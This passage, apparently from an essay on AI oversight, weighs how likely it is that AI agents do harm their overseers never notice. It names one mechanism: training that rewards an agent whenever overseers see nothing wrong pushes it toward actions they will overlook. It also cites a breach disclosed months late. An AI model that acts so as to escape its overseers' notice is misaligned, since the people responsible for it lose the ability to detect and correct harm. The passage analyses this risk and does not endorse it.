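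Evidence from current systems makes a large number of hidden cases less likely. Experts have understood most of the best mathematical results from AI within days or weeks, and Bodkin and colleagues think that AI-written code is still mostly within expert understanding, so it would be odd if agents were routinely doing harm by much more obscure means. However, mathematicians study results that somebody has announced and wants them to understand. Training that rewards an agent whenever its overseers see nothing wrong pushes it toward actions they will overlook, and those actions don't have to be very clever. Anyone could understand the breach in June, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about it until September.
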